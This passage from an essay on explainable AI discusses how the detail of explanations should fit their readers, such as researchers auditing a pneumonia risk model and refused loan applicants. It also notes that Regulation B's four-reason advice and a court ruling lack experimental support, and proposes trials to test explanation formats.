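The amount of detail needed in these cases depended on what the reader had to do. Researchers looking for unknown dangers in the pneumonia model needed to see the whole model, while a refused borrower needs a few true reasons that they can check and contest. Nyrup and Robinson's explanatory pragmatism would predict this pattern.

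An institution's adoption of a compromise is not evidence that the compromise leads to better decisions. Caruana and colleagues tested their model on past records and report no trial in which doctors used it to decide whom to admit. The commentary on Regulation B cites no experiment to support its advice about four reasons. The Court of Justice decided what people are entitled to know but did not decide whether knowing it makes lending more accurate or fair.

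A lender could study part of this by randomly giving refused applicants two, four or eight accurate reasons, then recording how many found errors in their files and how many later qualified for a loan. A hospital could compare admissions by doctors who see the graphs with those by doctors who see only a risk score. Such trials could help regulators choose a better number of reasons or a clearer display, but they would not settle whether people have a right to an explanation.
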